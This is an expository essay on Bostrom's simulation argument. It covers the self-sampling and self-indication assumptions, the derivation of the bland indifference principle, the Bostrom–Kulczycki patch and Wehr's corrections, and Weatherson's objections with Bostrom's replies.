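# The self-sampling assumption and the probability of being simulated in Bostrom's simulation argument

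## The simulation argument and the two sampling assumptions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) presented the simulation argument in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* He argued that at least one of three claims is true: almost no civilizations at our level survive long enough to acquire immense computing power, almost none of the survivors use it to simulate people like their ancestors, or almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations. He added that someone who knew the third claim was true should think that she very probably lives in a simulation herself. Bostrom bases this step on a rule of indifference, which he says follows from a stronger principle he had defended elsewhere, the self-sampling assumption (SSA).

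A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and Cr(A | B) is the credence in A on the supposition that B. A self-locating belief is a belief about who, where or when one is, rather than about what the world as a whole is like. Someone could know the complete history of the universe, including every simulated and unsimulated person in it, and still not know which of those people she is. The hypothesis "I am living in a computer simulation" (SIM) is self-locating in this way.

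### From computing power to three possibilities

The argument has two premises. The first, substrate-independence, comes from the philosophy of mind and holds that conscious experience does not require biological neurons and that a computer running the right processes would have it too. Bostrom assumes this, though he grants that some people dispute it. He needs only a weak form of the premise, in which copying the computational structure of a human brain in fine detail, perhaps synapse by synapse, would be enough to produce consciousness. Anyone who thinks that only living tissue can be conscious will reject the argument at this premise.

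The other premise is that simulating such minds would take little of a "posthuman" civilization's computing power. Bostrom uses this term for a civilization that has most of the technology that physical law and its supplies of matter and energy allow. He cites estimates that one human brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. Simulating the surroundings adds little computation, because a simulation needs only enough detail to keep the people inside from noticing anything odd. It can leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior and fill in what a microscope shows when somebody looks.

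An ancestor-simulation, in Bostrom's terms, simulates the entire mental history of humankind. He estimates that this would take 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations for 100 billion people living 50 years each. (The factors he lists multiply to about ten times that, but the error doesn't affect the argument.) A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10⁴² operations per second using mechanisms that physicists already understand. Even at the corrected upper figure, one such computer would simulate all of human mental history in about fifteen millionths of a second, and a posthuman civilization might build a great many of them.

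Bostrom then counts people. His formula uses these quantities:

- f_P is the fraction of all human-level civilizations that reach a posthuman stage.
- f_I is the share of posthuman civilizations with an interest in running ancestor-simulations. A civilization counts as interested if even a few of its members have both the wish and the means to run many of them.
- N_I is the average number of ancestor-simulations that an interested civilization runs.
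- H is the average number of people who live in a civilization before it becomes posthuman.
- f_sim is the fraction of all observers with human-type experiences who live in simulations.

For every H people in an original history there are, on average, f_P × f_I × N_I × H people in simulated ones. The simulated share of the total is therefore

f_sim = (f_P f_I N_I H) / (f_P f_I N_I H + H)

and, since H cancels,

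f_sim = f_P f_I N_I / (f_P f_I N_I + 1).

Suppose that one civilization in ten becomes posthuman, that one in ten of those is interested, and that each interested civilization runs a million ancestor-simulations. Then f_P f_I N_I = 0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 10,000, and f_sim is 10,000/10,001, or about 0.9999. To bring f_sim down to one half with the same N_I, the product of f_P and f_I would have to fall to one in a million, so at least one of the two fractions would have to be one in a thousand or less. If N_I is a trillion, at least one of them has to be one in a million or less. The larger N_I gets, the harder it is to keep f_sim away from 1 without pushing f_P or f_I towards 0, and the computing estimates suggest that N_I could be enormous. Hence at least one of the following holds:

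(1) f_P ≈ 0

(2) f_I ≈ 0

(3) f_sim ≈ 1

More than one of the argument's three propositions can be true at once. For example, if only one civilization in ten thousand became posthuman, f_sim could still be close to 1, provided those few ran enough simulations.

Cancelling H relies on an unstated assumption that a simulated history contains about as many people as the average original one. If the civilizations that went on to run simulations had unusually small early populations, the simulated share would be lower than the formula gives. According to Bostrom's website on the simulation argument, a 2011 article he wrote with Kulczycki reports a bug in the original argument and proposes two patches, each of which keeps the conclusion.

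Possibility (1) covers more than imminent catastrophe. A species might stay near our present level for a very long time and then die out, or its technology might collapse and leave primitive societies behind. Possibility (2) requires that virtually every posthuman civilization either lacks even a few rich individuals who want to run ancestor-simulations or effectively stops them from doing so.

Harris (2023), in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, still defends (2). He argues that civilizations that cannot rule out being simulated have a motive to abstain from running simulations, because nested simulations use computing power at the levels beneath, and whoever runs those levels might respond by switching them off. Bostrom replies on his website that the abstention would have to be nearly universal. The formula supports this if N_I is large enough. With f_P at 0.1 and N_I at a trillion,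 f_sim is still 0.99999 when only one in a million posthuman civilizations is interested.

### The step to a credence, and Bostrom's own figures

The three possibilities describe populations and don't by themselves determine what a particular person should believe about herself. Bostrom therefore adds the bland indifference principle, Cr(SIM | f_sim = x) = x, which applies to people who have no other information on whether they live in a simulation. The principle sets a person's credence in SIM given a value of x, but it doesn't help determine x. Someone who expects most civilizations to perish or to lose interest in running simulations can therefore accept both the three-way conclusion and the principle and still think SIM unlikely.

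Bostrom's published credences in SIM have stayed below one half. In the 2003 paper he thought it sensible, given how little anyone knows, to divide credence "roughly evenly" between the three possibilities. That gives SIM about a third, if (1) and (2) stand for worlds with few simulated people. Bostrom (2005), in *Why Make a Matrix?*, an essay for a popular book on the *Matrix* films, called a degree of belief of "something like 20%" reasonable. Tierney (2007), in the *New York Times* column *Our Lives, Controlled From Some Guy’s Couch*, quotes him as saying that 20 percent was his "gut feeling, and it's nothing more than that". When the philosopher Anthony Brueckner took him to be arguing that we live in a simulation, Bostrom (2009), in *The Simulation Argument: Some Explanations*, replied that he believed "we are probably not simulated".

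People still cite the 20% figure as Bostrom's view. Harris attributes it to him based on the 2005 essay, and also reports a figure of roughly 25% from the philosopher David Chalmers. The 20% figure fairly reflects what Bostrom wrote in 2005, but he has since become more guarded. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) assigns SIM a "substantial probability" and tends not to give a number, partly because a number could convey a false sense of precision.

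Bostrom did not calculate any of these figures, and he gave no argument for moving from about a third to a fifth. They are judgements about whether civilizations survive and what they would want to do with their computers, and new evidence on those questions should change them. For instance, if our civilization came close to technological maturity with no serious danger in sight, Bostrom would lower his credence in (1) and raise it in (2) and (3).

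### Reasoning from one's own existence

SSA comes from *Anthropic Bias* (Bostrom, 2002), which examines observation selection effects, the biases that arise because evidence can reach only those in a position to observe it. For example, the fact that intelligent life evolved on our planet is only weak evidence that it evolves easily, because anyone who asks how easily it evolves will be living on a planet where it did, however rare that is.

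Bostrom proposed that in such cases one should "reason as if one were a random sample" from the observers in one's reference class, meaning the set of observers from which one treats oneself as sampled. This is SSA. The set includes only observers who actually exist, past, present or future. SSA is a rule for setting conditional credences. If a hypothesis implies that three quarters of the observers in the class have some property, then someone with no other evidence about whether she has it should have a credence of 3/4, given that hypothesis, that she does. No physical lottery assigned anyone a birthplace, and Bostrom denies that SSA requires one.

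Bostrom treated SSA as a first approximation and later replaced it with a version for observer-moments, which are brief segments of an observer's life. Under the strong self-sampling assumption (SSSA), one's present observer-moment counts as a random sample from all the observer-moments in its reference class. In his example, Mr. Amnesiac is the only person who ever exists. He spends two hours in one room and then one hour in another, and he cannot retain memories. SSA does not help him work out which room he is in, since there is only one observer to sample. Under SSSA, his credence in being in the first room should always be 2/3.

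Under the rival principle, the self-indication assumption (SIA), one's existence is evidence that should lead one, other things equal, to "favor hypotheses according to which many observers exist" over hypotheses with few, in Bostrom's wording. The weighting is proportional, so a hypothesis with twice as many observers gets twice the weight. In *Anthropic Bias*, SIA is an assumption added to SSA. Later writers commonly use the name for the two combined, a single rule that weights each hypothesis by the number of observers who might be you and then divides the hypothesis's credence equally among them.

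A coin toss example distinguishes SSA from SIA in this commonly used sense. In an otherwise empty world, a machine tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the machine creates one person, in Room 1. If it lands heads, the machine creates ten people, in Rooms 1 to 10. Everyone knows the set-up, but the rooms are dark, so nobody can see a room number.

Under SSA, a person in one of these rooms has learned nothing about the coin, because someone would have existed whether it landed heads or tails. Her credence in heads stays at 1/2 and is divided equally among the ten heads rooms, so each gets 1/20. Under SIA, she multiplies the prior probability of each outcome by the number of people it contains, which gives 1/2 × 10 for heads and 1/2 × 1 for tails. The odds are therefore 10 to 1 for heads, and her credence in being any particular one of the eleven possible people is 1/11.

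Then the lights come on and she sees that she is in Room 1. This was certain if the coin landed tails and had a one in ten chance if it landed heads, so learning her room number divides the odds of heads against tails by ten under either sampling assumption.

| Odds of heads (ten people) to tails (one person) | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Before she knows her room | 1 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| After she finds herself in Room 1 | 1 to 10 | 1 to 1 |

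In Bostrom's own version, Incubator, a coin toss creates one person if it lands tails and two people with different beard colours if it lands heads. When someone learns that he has the beard colour that occurs in both cases, his credence in tails rises from 1/2 to 2/3 under SSA alone, and from 1/3 to 1/2 with SIA added.

Both assumptions have consequences that many people find hard to accept. Under SSA, the woman in Room 1 concludes that the odds are ten to one that a fair coin landed tails. The same reasoning about human birth order produces the doomsday argument, which holds that our early position in history is evidence that the total number of humans will be small. SIA cancels that shift in probability, and Bostrom thought this might be the strongest point in its favor. But it does so only for people who know their position. For those who don't, SIA favors populous worlds, a preference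 Bostrom found "very hard to justify", and he rejected SIA.

SSA has its own difficulty in deciding what belongs in the reference class. Suppose the coin toss is changed so that heads produces one person in Room 1 and nine rocks in the other rooms. Finding oneself in Room 1 is then no evidence about the toss, and the odds stay even, because nobody could have turned out to be a rock. Rocks are therefore outside the class. Ten ordinary people would all be inside it, even if they differed in sex and genes or lived centuries apart. Bostrom found it much less clear whether the class includes a gifted chimpanzee, a Neanderthal, a person who cannot follow the reasoning, or a superintelligent computer. Later in the book he allowed the class to vary from one observer-moment to another.

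Under SSA, the odds on heads also depend on whether the reference class includes people outside the experiment. If it includes a million bystanders who know they are not in any of the rooms, then being in a room is rare, and about ten times as probable on heads as on tails. The odds on heads before the lights come on therefore rise from even to almost 10 to 1. Under SIA they were already 10 to 1, and the bystanders change nothing. The choice of reference class makes this difference because heads and tails imply different numbers of observers. Hypotheses about how many ancestor-simulations are ever run also imply different numbers of observers, so the choice between SSA and SIA affects the overall credence in SIM.

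## From random sampling to the bland indifference principle

The choice between SSA and SIA does not affect the bland indifference principle (BIP), because BIP takes the fraction of simulated people as given. Both assumptions imply it, by almost the same derivation.

### Deriving the principle

In a single possible world where f_sim = x, let the reference class be the n people with human-type experiences, of whom xn live in simulations. Under SSA, someone who knows that this is her world, but has no idea which of the n people she is, should have a credence of 1/n in being each of them. Her credence in SIM is the sum of her credences in being each simulated person, which is xn × 1/n = x.

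Usually she won't know which world she is in, since worlds with very different populations and histories can have the same f_sim. Her credence in SIM is then a weighted average over all the worlds w in which f_sim = x:

Cr(SIM | f_sim = x) = Σ Cr(w | f_sim = x) × Cr(SIM | w) = x × Σ Cr(w | f_sim = x) = x

The last step holds because the weights add up to 1. Suppose she knows that 90% of people are simulated but can't tell whether there are a thousand people or ten million. Her credence in SIM is 0.9 given either number, so it is 0.9 overall, however she divides her credence between the two numbers.

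SIA changes only the weights given to the worlds. If the two worlds start out equally probable, SSA keeps them so, while SIA makes the large one 10,000 times as probable as the small one. But SIA also divides credence equally among the people within each world, so the average is still 0.9. SSA is therefore sufficient for BIP but not necessary. Any rule that divides credence equally within each world is enough, so someone who rejects SSA because of the doomsday argument can keep BIP.

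The choice of reference class matters less here than it did in the coin toss example. If the class also includes posthumans, a person with human-type experiences can rule out being one of them and divide her credence equally among the rest. But the class must contain both simulated and unsimulated humans, because if it contained only unsimulated ones, her credence in SIM would be zero.

Infinitely many possibilities raise further problems. In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, the philosopher Brian Weatherson (2005) imagined a scientist who wakes twice in one night, can't tell the awakenings apart, and doesn't know the half-life of a new element. The half-life could be any value in a continuous range, so she gives each exact value a credence of zero. A rule that only requires equal credence in two positions within the same fully specified world then doesn't constrain her, because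 every such position gets zero. The derivation of BIP avoids this by fixing her credence conditional on each world, but it must still assume that if her credence is x conditional on every possibility, it is x overall. With infinitely many possibilities, this assumption depends on countable additivity, the axiom that the probability of an infinite list of exclusive possibilities is the sum of their probabilities. Weatherson notes that indifference among infinitely many duplicates violates this axiom, since each duplicate gets zero and the total must be one.

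In an infinite world, f_sim may not be defined. Bostrom suggests using densities in that case. This means drawing a sphere around the computer that ultimately runs our simulation, finding the simulated fraction inside it, and taking the limit as the sphere grows. The original argument sets the problem aside, and the derivation above holds for finite populations.

People who have other information on whether they are simulated can update on it using Bayes' theorem. If x = 0.999, the odds of being simulated start at 999 to 1. Evidence that is ten times as likely for an unsimulated person as for a simulated one reduces them to 99.9 to 1, which is still a credence of about 0.99. If x = 0.9, the same evidence reduces the credence to about 0.47.

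Evidence can also raise the credence. Bostrom suggests that a world-famous person might have an extra reason to suspect she is simulated, since simulators might run partial simulations that feature only outstanding people. He calls the epistemology of such reasoning "murky".

### Why BIP needs less than the doomsday argument

Bostrom cites *Anthropic Bias* and an earlier article for the stronger principle behind BIP, and in 2025 he still described BIP as a trivial special case of that principle. The derivation supports this description, but it also shows that BIP doesn't need most of SSA's strength.

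Bostrom's earlier article, *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (2001), shows what the rest of that strength is used for. Suppose someone has a credence of 5% that 200 billion humans will ever live and 95% that 200 trillion will. She then considers that she is roughly the 60 billionth human. If she is a random sample from all humans, that birth rank is a thousand times as likely with the smaller total as with the larger, so her credence in the smaller total rises from 5% to 98%.

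To reach this result, she has to count herself as a random draw from a class that includes people born in the distant future, although she knows she is not one of them. Bostrom noted that if people stopped treating themselves as random samples once they knew their position, SSA would be only "a restricted and fairly toothless version of the principle of indifference". This restricted version would not support the doomsday argument, but it would be enough for BIP, which divides credence among people one might be.

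The contrast is slightly less sharp than Bostrom suggests. The fraction f_sim covers everyone with human-type experiences, including medieval peasants, and a reader of his paper knows she isn't one. She can set her credence equal to f_sim only if simulated people are about as common at her own point in history as they are among humans in general. A 2011 correction to the argument depended on this point.

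BIP is also narrower than the old principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to any hypotheses that one has no reason to choose between. That principle gives contradictory answers when there is more than one way to list the hypotheses. For example, suppose a square has sides between 0 and 2 metres long. Indifference over lengths makes it 50% probable that the side is under 1 metre. Indifference over areas, which run from 0 to 4 square metres, makes it 25% probable that the area is under 1 square metre, though this is the same event. BIP avoids the problem because it prescribes indifference only about which observer one is, and in a finite world those hypotheses can be listed one per observer.

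### Identical minds and similar minds

Bostrom holds that the bland indifference principle applies in two situations. In one, all the minds are exactly alike, with the same experiences and information. In the other, they are alike only in being typically human, and each has its own experiences.

The philosopher Adam Elga defended a principle for identical minds in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004). Dr. Evil, safe in his base on the moon, learns that his enemies have made a duplicate of him whose experiences are indistinguishable from his own, and that they will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should be exactly as confident that he is the duplicate as that he is Dr. Evil. His general rule is "Similar centered worlds deserve equal credence". A centered world is a possible world with one individual and one time marked in it. Two centered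 worlds are similar if they belong to the same possible world and the marked individuals couldn't tell from their experiences which of the two situations they were in. The rule applies only within one possible world, so it doesn't require anyone to treat the ordinary world and a world in which she is a brain in a vat as equally probable, a stronger claim that Elga calls absurd.

Elga's argument concerns a sleeper named Al. Overnight, researchers duplicate Al and toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. The toss doesn't affect the duplication. When Al wakes, he can't tell whether he is Al or the duplicate. Elga says that Al's credence in heads should be 10%, and that it should remain 10% if he supposes that he is Al. Elga adds that it should also be 10% if Al supposes that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails. Together, these claims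 imply that Al should divide his credence evenly between being Al and being the duplicate.

Only the added claim is controversial. Someone who was 80% confident of being Al would reject it, because on that supposition his credence in heads would be 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. Elga defends it with a variant in which the researchers wake only Al if the coin lands heads and only the duplicate if it lands tails. Al knew the evening before that heads had a 10% chance, and Elga argues that he learns nothing about the toss by waking up. A critic could answer that Al wakes with memories of being Al, which favour heads. Elga holds that a person should not trust such memories when he knows that a duplicate would have them too and be misled by them, and his argument is only as persuasive as this view.

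Even if Elga's principle succeeds, it is too narrow for the simulation argument. *Philosophy in the Newspapers*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, points out that human experience is so varied that perhaps nobody else, simulated or not, has experiences exactly like mine. I would then be the only member of my class, and if I am not simulated, the unsimulated share of that class is 100%. Bostrom's argument therefore depends on BIP holding for minds that are merely similar. SSA covers such minds, since people with different experiences can belong to one reference class, but it is less clear how different they can be. Bostrom says that he concentrated on ancestor-simulations because the method is "more solid" there, and he is unsure whether indifference extends to very different observer-moments.

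### Bostrom's three supports

Bostrom had no space to repeat the defence of SSA, so he offered three shorter considerations for BIP, including an analogy with genetics. Suppose 30% of people carry a certain DNA sequence that has no outward effect and correlates with nothing observable. A woman who has never taken a genetic test should be 30% confident that she carries it. This holds even though carriers and non-carriers have different minds, because the differences are unrelated to the sequence. The analogy is the most useful of the three considerations because it concerns minds that are similar but not identical.

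One weakness of the analogy is that parents pass on genes by a chance process, and that process, not just the proportion, might be what justifies the 30% credence. *Against Self-Location* (2024) makes this kind of distinction. No physical process assigns a person to a real or simulated body, so a credence in SIM is purely self-locating. If there is no rationally compelling way to set such credences, a high credence in SIM is permissible, but so is a low one.

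In an example from Bostrom's 2001 article, a hundred prisoners sit in a hundred cells, 90 of them painted blue on the outside and 10 red. It seems that each prisoner should be 90% confident that his cell is blue. Bostrom argues that this holds even if physical laws had always determined which cell each prisoner would occupy, so long as the prisoners can't work out where those laws would put them. Anyone who agrees accepts that a known proportion can guide credence without a random process. Allowing the prisoners to believe what they like would also give a reason to reject BIP, but that view is hard to accept.

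Bostrom next considers betting. If almost everyone is simulated and everyone bets on being simulated, almost everyone wins. He uses the same reasoning against the suggestion that we might belong to an early generation, before anyone has built a simulation. If everyone who ever lives guesses that they belong to such a generation, and most people are simulated, most of them guess wrong.

But counting winners doesn't establish that credence should equal x. When x = 0.9, people who are certain they are simulated win just as often as people who are 90% confident. Their results differ only when the odds vary. Suppose each person has credence p in SIM and will buy or sell, for p dollars, a ticket that pays one dollar if that person is simulated. If p is greater than x, a bookmaker can sell everyone a ticket, and the group is certain to lose p − x dollars per person. If p is less than x, the bookmaker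 can buy a ticket from everyone, and the group is certain to lose x − p dollars per person. The group avoids a certain loss only if p = x.

This version of the argument yields BIP, but only on the assumption that everyone should have the same credence. A population would do even better if its simulated members all bet that they are simulated and its unsimulated members all bet that they are not. People could follow that policy only if they could tell which group they were in. The betting argument therefore works only if simulated and unsimulated people have relevantly similar evidence, which Weatherson disputes.

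The remaining consideration is a series of cases in which 98%, 99%, 99.9% and 99.9999% of people are simulated. If everyone were simulated, one could deduce that one was simulated, so it seems reasonable that credence should approach certainty as the fraction approaches one. This supports a high credence when x is close to 1, which is all that possibility (3) requires, but it doesn't support BIP for other values. A rule that set credence equal to x² would also approach certainty, giving about 0.96 when x is 0.98, but it would give only 0.25 when x is 0.5.

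The squared rule fails for a different reason. If half of all people are simulated, it gives a credence of 0.25 in being simulated and 0.25 in being unsimulated, but the two should add up to 1. Setting credence equal to the proportion avoids this problem. However, the objection to the squared rule works only if the same rule has to apply to both groups, and the series of cases provides no argument for that.

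### Which people to count

Everything so far takes x as given. Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011), in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, showed how far off the formula for f_sim can be when simulated histories have fewer people than the average original history.

Suppose that only two civilizations exist. One has 1,000 people and dies out. The other has 10 people before it becomes posthuman, and then runs one simulation of its own history. Half the civilizations become posthuman and each of those runs one simulation, so the formula gives 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or 33%. But only 10 of the 1,020 people are simulated, about 1%. The formula is wrong here because it uses the average population of the two civilizations, 505, for a simulated history that contains only 10 people.

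With other numbers, all three of the argument's possibilities can be false at once. For example, 99 civilizations of 10 people might each run a thousand simulations, while one civilization of a billion people dies out. Almost every civilization then becomes posthuman and runs simulations, yet only about one person in a thousand is simulated.

One of the two patches assumes that civilizations that never run many simulations do not have, on average, astronomically more people before any posthuman stage than civilizations that do. Bostrom and Kulczycki illustrate this with a factor of one million. If simulating civilizations typically have 100 billion people before becoming posthuman, the others would need to average more than 100 million billion for the assumption to fail. Reaching that total at a steady population of 20 billion would take about 100 million years, and they think a species would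 either die out or become posthuman well before then.

This patch needs more simulations than its wording suggests. Wehr (2017), in *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments*, found that the proof in the article's appendix uses a different limit on the population ratio, N divided by one million, where N is the number of simulations that counts as significant. The two limits coincide only when N is a trillion. With a population ratio of up to one million and thresholds of 1% for possibilities (1) and (2) and 99% for (3), Wehr calculated that N has to be about 0.99 trillion. A planet-sized computer could run that many in under twelve days at Bostrom's estimate of at most 10³⁶ operations per ancestor-simulation, or in about six months at the corrected upper figure. But possibility (2) then means only that few posthuman civilizations run a trillion simulations, which is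 much easier to believe than that few run any.

The other patch changes the population instead. We know roughly where we are in our own history, whether or not that history is simulated, so we can count only the people who share our historical position. Bostrom and Kulczycki use a "computer age birth rank", which orders people by how close their births were to the creation of the first processor to run at one megahertz. Suppose that my rank is one billion. A history can contain at most one person with that rank, however many people lived before or after. Applied to the two small civilizations, with a suitably lower rank that occurs once in each history, the method gives these counts:

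| People counted | Civilization that dies out | Civilization that survives | Simulated history | Simulated share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 10 | 10 | about 1% |
| Those with a given birth rank | 1 | 1 | 1 | 33% |

The 33% from the original formula is the correct probability of being simulated for a person who knows her birth rank, because she knows she is not one of the other 999 members of the extinct civilization. For her, x in the bland indifference principle (BIP) is the fraction of people at her historical position who are simulated.

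The patch works only if a substantial fraction of the histories that lead to simulations contain someone at the chosen position, and such people are not vastly more numerous in histories that don't lead to simulations. Wehr objects that the fraction should be substantial compared with the corresponding fraction of other histories. This is correct, but it makes little difference in the birth-rank example, where virtually every history that leads to simulations should contain such a person. Even if only a tenth of them did, the proportion among other histories could be at most ten times as high.

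We must also have no further information suggesting that we are unsimulated. Bostrom and Kulczycki give a hypothetical example of such information. Suppose we had reason to think that civilizations always build ancestor-simulations within a year of their first one-megahertz processor, and that they shut down any simulation whose inhabitants fail to do the same within a few years. We have had such processors for decades and still can't build ancestor-simulations, so we would have evidence that we are not in one. Bostrom and Kulczycki know of no actual evidence of this kind.

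## Weatherson's objections and Bostrom's reply

In *Are You a Sim?*, Weatherson (2003) accepts the simulation argument up to its last step. He expects that conscious simulated people will eventually far outnumber everyone else, but he denies that this obliges anyone to think she is probably one of them. Bostrom is more cautious about the numbers and writes on his website that we lack grounds for ruling out any of the three possibilities. Their dispute is about the bland indifference principle (BIP), and about whether someone who knew that f_sim was above 0.9 could still reasonably be confident that she was not simulated.

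Weatherson calls a conscious simulated person a Sim and an unsimulated one a human. His example is Rat, who is much like us but perfectly rational.

### Four readings of the general rule

Bostrom defends BIP partly by analogy with other properties, such as carrying a gene. Weatherson therefore treats BIP as an instance of a general rule that, for any property Φ, Cr(Φ | f_Φ = x) = x, where f_Φ is the fraction of human-like people who have Φ. He looks for a true reading of the rule that still implies BIP.

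The rule is false if it covers every property and Cr stands for Rat's present credences. For example, Rat may know that few people like spaghetti westerns and also know that she does. Bostrom agrees that the rule is false on this reading.

An obvious repair is to limit the rule to properties that Rat doesn't know whether she has. Weatherson has a counterexample to this version. Last night Rat stubbed her toe while listening to bootleg recordings of the Go-Betweens, watching baseball, drinking vodka and thinking about the simulation argument in her rocking chair. Let C be the property of having had an experience almost exactly like that. Rat knows that she has C and is nearly certain that nobody else does. Weatherson then defines two artificial properties:

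- A *suman* is a human with C or a Sim without C.
- A *him* is a Sim with C or a human without C.

Rat doesn't know whether she is a Sim, so she doesn't know whether she is a suman either. Since almost nobody has C, nearly all Sims are sumans and nearly all humans are not. If more than 90% of people are Sims, it is safe to say that more than 85% are sumans. The rule then makes Rat's credence in being a Sim greater than 0.9 and her credence in being a suman greater than 0.85. Only Sims without C are both, so

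Cr(Sim without C) ≥ Cr(Sim) + Cr(suman) − 1 > 0.9 + 0.85 − 1 = 0.75.

Her credence in C must therefore be below 0.25, although she knows that she has C.

Bostrom replied in *The Simulation Argument: Reply to Weatherson* (*Philosophical Quarterly*, 2005). He argues that the rule states a conditional credence, which Rat must then update on C. He compares this to drawing a ball from an urn. If all I know is that 90% of the balls are black, my credence that the next ball drawn is black should be 0.9. Once I see that the ball is white, my credence falls to zero, but that doesn't show that 0.9 was wrong.

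To see how updating removes the contradiction, suppose there are 900 Sims and 100 humans, and define C a little more loosely so that nine Sims and one human have it. There are then 892 sumans: the human with C and the 891 Sims without it. Before Rat takes C into account, her credence is 0.9 in being a Sim and 0.892 in being a suman. Of the ten people with C, nine are Sims and one is a suman. After she updates on C, her credence in being a Sim is still 0.9, but her credence in being a suman has fallen to 0.1.

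Weatherson also considers a formal restriction that would exclude suman. The rule would not apply to a property if Rat knew that having it would mean having some more specific property as well. This excludes both suman and Sim, because Rat knows that if she is a suman, she is a human with C, and that if she is a Sim, she is a Sim with C. With Sim excluded, BIP no longer follows. Bostrom's reply makes the restriction unnecessary, since updating on C gives an acceptable credence for both properties.

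However, Rat's credence in being a Sim stayed at 0.9 after updating only because 1% of Sims and 1% of humans had C. If nine humans and one Sim had C, her credence in being a Sim would fall to 0.1, while her credence in being a suman would stay at about 0.9. Bostrom therefore needs a reason to think that evidence like C is irrelevant to being a Sim.

### Having no reason and having a reason

Weatherson's remaining reading treats the rule as a constraint on Rat's prior credences, before she has any evidence. He finds this version reasonable, but BIP is about the credences of people who have a great deal of evidence. Getting from one to the other takes an argument:

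- P1. A priori, Rat's credence in being a Sim, given that f_sim = x, is x.
- P2. All of Rat's evidence is probabilistically independent of whether she is a Sim.
- Conclusion. Rat's current credence in being a Sim, given that f_sim = x, is x.

Weatherson rejects P2. His wording of it is also stronger than Bostrom needs. News that computers are getting faster might lead Rat to expect a higher f_sim, and so raise her credence in being a Sim. Bostrom replaces P2 with the weaker premise P2*, that her evidence is roughly independent of whether she is a Sim, given f_sim. The news about computers is compatible with P2*, because it affects her credence only through f_sim. Rough independence is enough when x is close to 1, because weak evidence then makes little difference.

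Weatherson's doubts about P2 mostly carry over to P2*. One is that pieces of evidence can each be irrelevant to a hypothesis and still be relevant together. Suppose two people each toss a fair coin. Learning that the first coin landed heads doesn't change the probability that the coins match, and neither does learning that the second did, but the two facts together prove that they match. Rat therefore can't establish P2* by checking her experiences one at a time.

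In his original paper, Bostrom applies BIP to people who have no information indicating that their experiences are more or less likely than others to be simulated. Weatherson's more serious objection is that P2 requires a reason to think C is irrelevant to being a Sim, and the lack of a reason to think it relevant is not enough. Rat also has no particular reason to think that C is more or less likely for a suman than for a him. If that were enough, C would be irrelevant both to being a suman and to being a Sim, and the contradiction would return.

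P2* doesn't answer this objection, since it only states more carefully the independence that needs defending. Bostrom's DNA analogy stipulates that the sequence correlates with nothing observable, which gives a woman a positive reason to ignore her experiences. That kind of reason is missing for Sims and humans, because nobody has compared their experiences in this way.

Ancestor-simulations, though, are meant to reproduce human history, so simulated people should stub their toes and listen to obscure bands about as often as the originals did. In the example with 900 Sims and 100 humans, C would be irrelevant to being a suman only if it were about 81 times as common among humans as among Sims, and nothing about ancestor-simulations suggests such a difference. This defence is weaker for simulations made as entertainment or to study unusual lives, because their makers might choose very different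 experiences.

Weatherson also considers separating the two properties by how natural they are. Being human is a natural property, while being a suman is contrived, like the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "grue", which applies to things that are green if examined before some date and blue otherwise. But he thinks this reverses Goodman's lesson. Our evidence should make us confident that all emeralds are green, not that they are all grue, so hypotheses about natural properties should be especially sensitive to evidence. P2 makes the natural hypothesis that Rat is human insensitive to all her experiences. The DNA case is a counterexample to this reasoning, because carrying the sequence is a natural property, yet a woman's everyday experiences give her no evidence about whether she carries it.

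In his 2005 article on Elga's principle, Weatherson added that applying an indifference principle means confusing risk with uncertainty. A proposition is risky when we can give it a definite probability and uncertain when we can't. He takes uncertainty to be our default state and calls getting beyond it "a cognitive achievement". On this view, Rat may have no definite credence that she is a Sim. That would be a reason to reject BIP, but it wouldn't give her grounds for confidence that she is human.

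### Seeing a dagger and sim-seeing one

P2 also fails if Rat's evidence includes more than her experiences. According to externalism about evidence, someone who sees a dagger has different evidence from a Sim who "sim-sees" a "sim-dagger", even if the two cases seem the same to them. Weatherson adds a version based on the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's view that evidence consists of the stimulation of our sense organs. A Sim has no eyes, so if Rat's evidence includes the fact that light is striking her eyes, it entails that she is human.

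A Sim would not notice that her evidence was different from a human's. Weatherson argued in his 2004 blog post, *Philosophy in the Newspapers*, that this doesn't matter, because one situation can be indiscriminable from another without the reverse being true. After four martinis he can't tell that his abilities are worse than they were after two, but after two he can still tell that he can safely walk down steep steps. He gave a more extreme example in the comments, where he said that a rock can't tell that it isn't a person, though a person can easily tell that she isn't a rock. Similarly, a Sim may be unable to tell that she isn't human even though a human can tell that she isn't a Sim.

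The rock is a poor comparison because it has no beliefs, whereas a Sim may reason as well as a human and conclude as confidently that she is human. Weatherson accepts that his defence is useless to anyone who is simulated, but says he is not trying to convince a sceptic. Bostrom's argument is supposed to start from ordinary beliefs, so Weatherson thinks he may keep his ordinary belief that he is material until someone gives him a reason to drop it.

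Bostrom responds with the example of a hall of mirrors. A visitor who knows that most of the objects she seems to see there are reflections should not be confident that any particular one is real, even if she is looking at a real one. An externalist can agree, since information about one's surroundings can undermine what one would otherwise know by looking. The information that f_sim is very high seems to be of this kind.

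Weatherson prefers a comparison with feeling warm. If 99.999% of conscious beings felt cold, someone who felt warm would have no reason to doubt that they felt warm. But Sims have the impression that they are human, whereas people who feel cold don't have the impression that they feel warm, so the hall of mirrors is the closer comparison.

Bostrom defended BIP against externalism again in an email exchange that the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2011) published on his blog as *Bostrom's Response to My Discussion of the Simulation Argument*. Bostrom appealed to his series of cases in which the simulated fraction approaches one. Schwitzgebel answered that a single unsimulated person might still have different grounds for her belief than all the Sims have for theirs. He argued that the real Napoleon doesn't have to lower his confidence that he is Napoleon to one in 10,000, however many deluded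 people think they are Napoleon. Schwitzgebel granted that the two cases differ in important ways, one being that the deluded people reason badly, while Sims need not.

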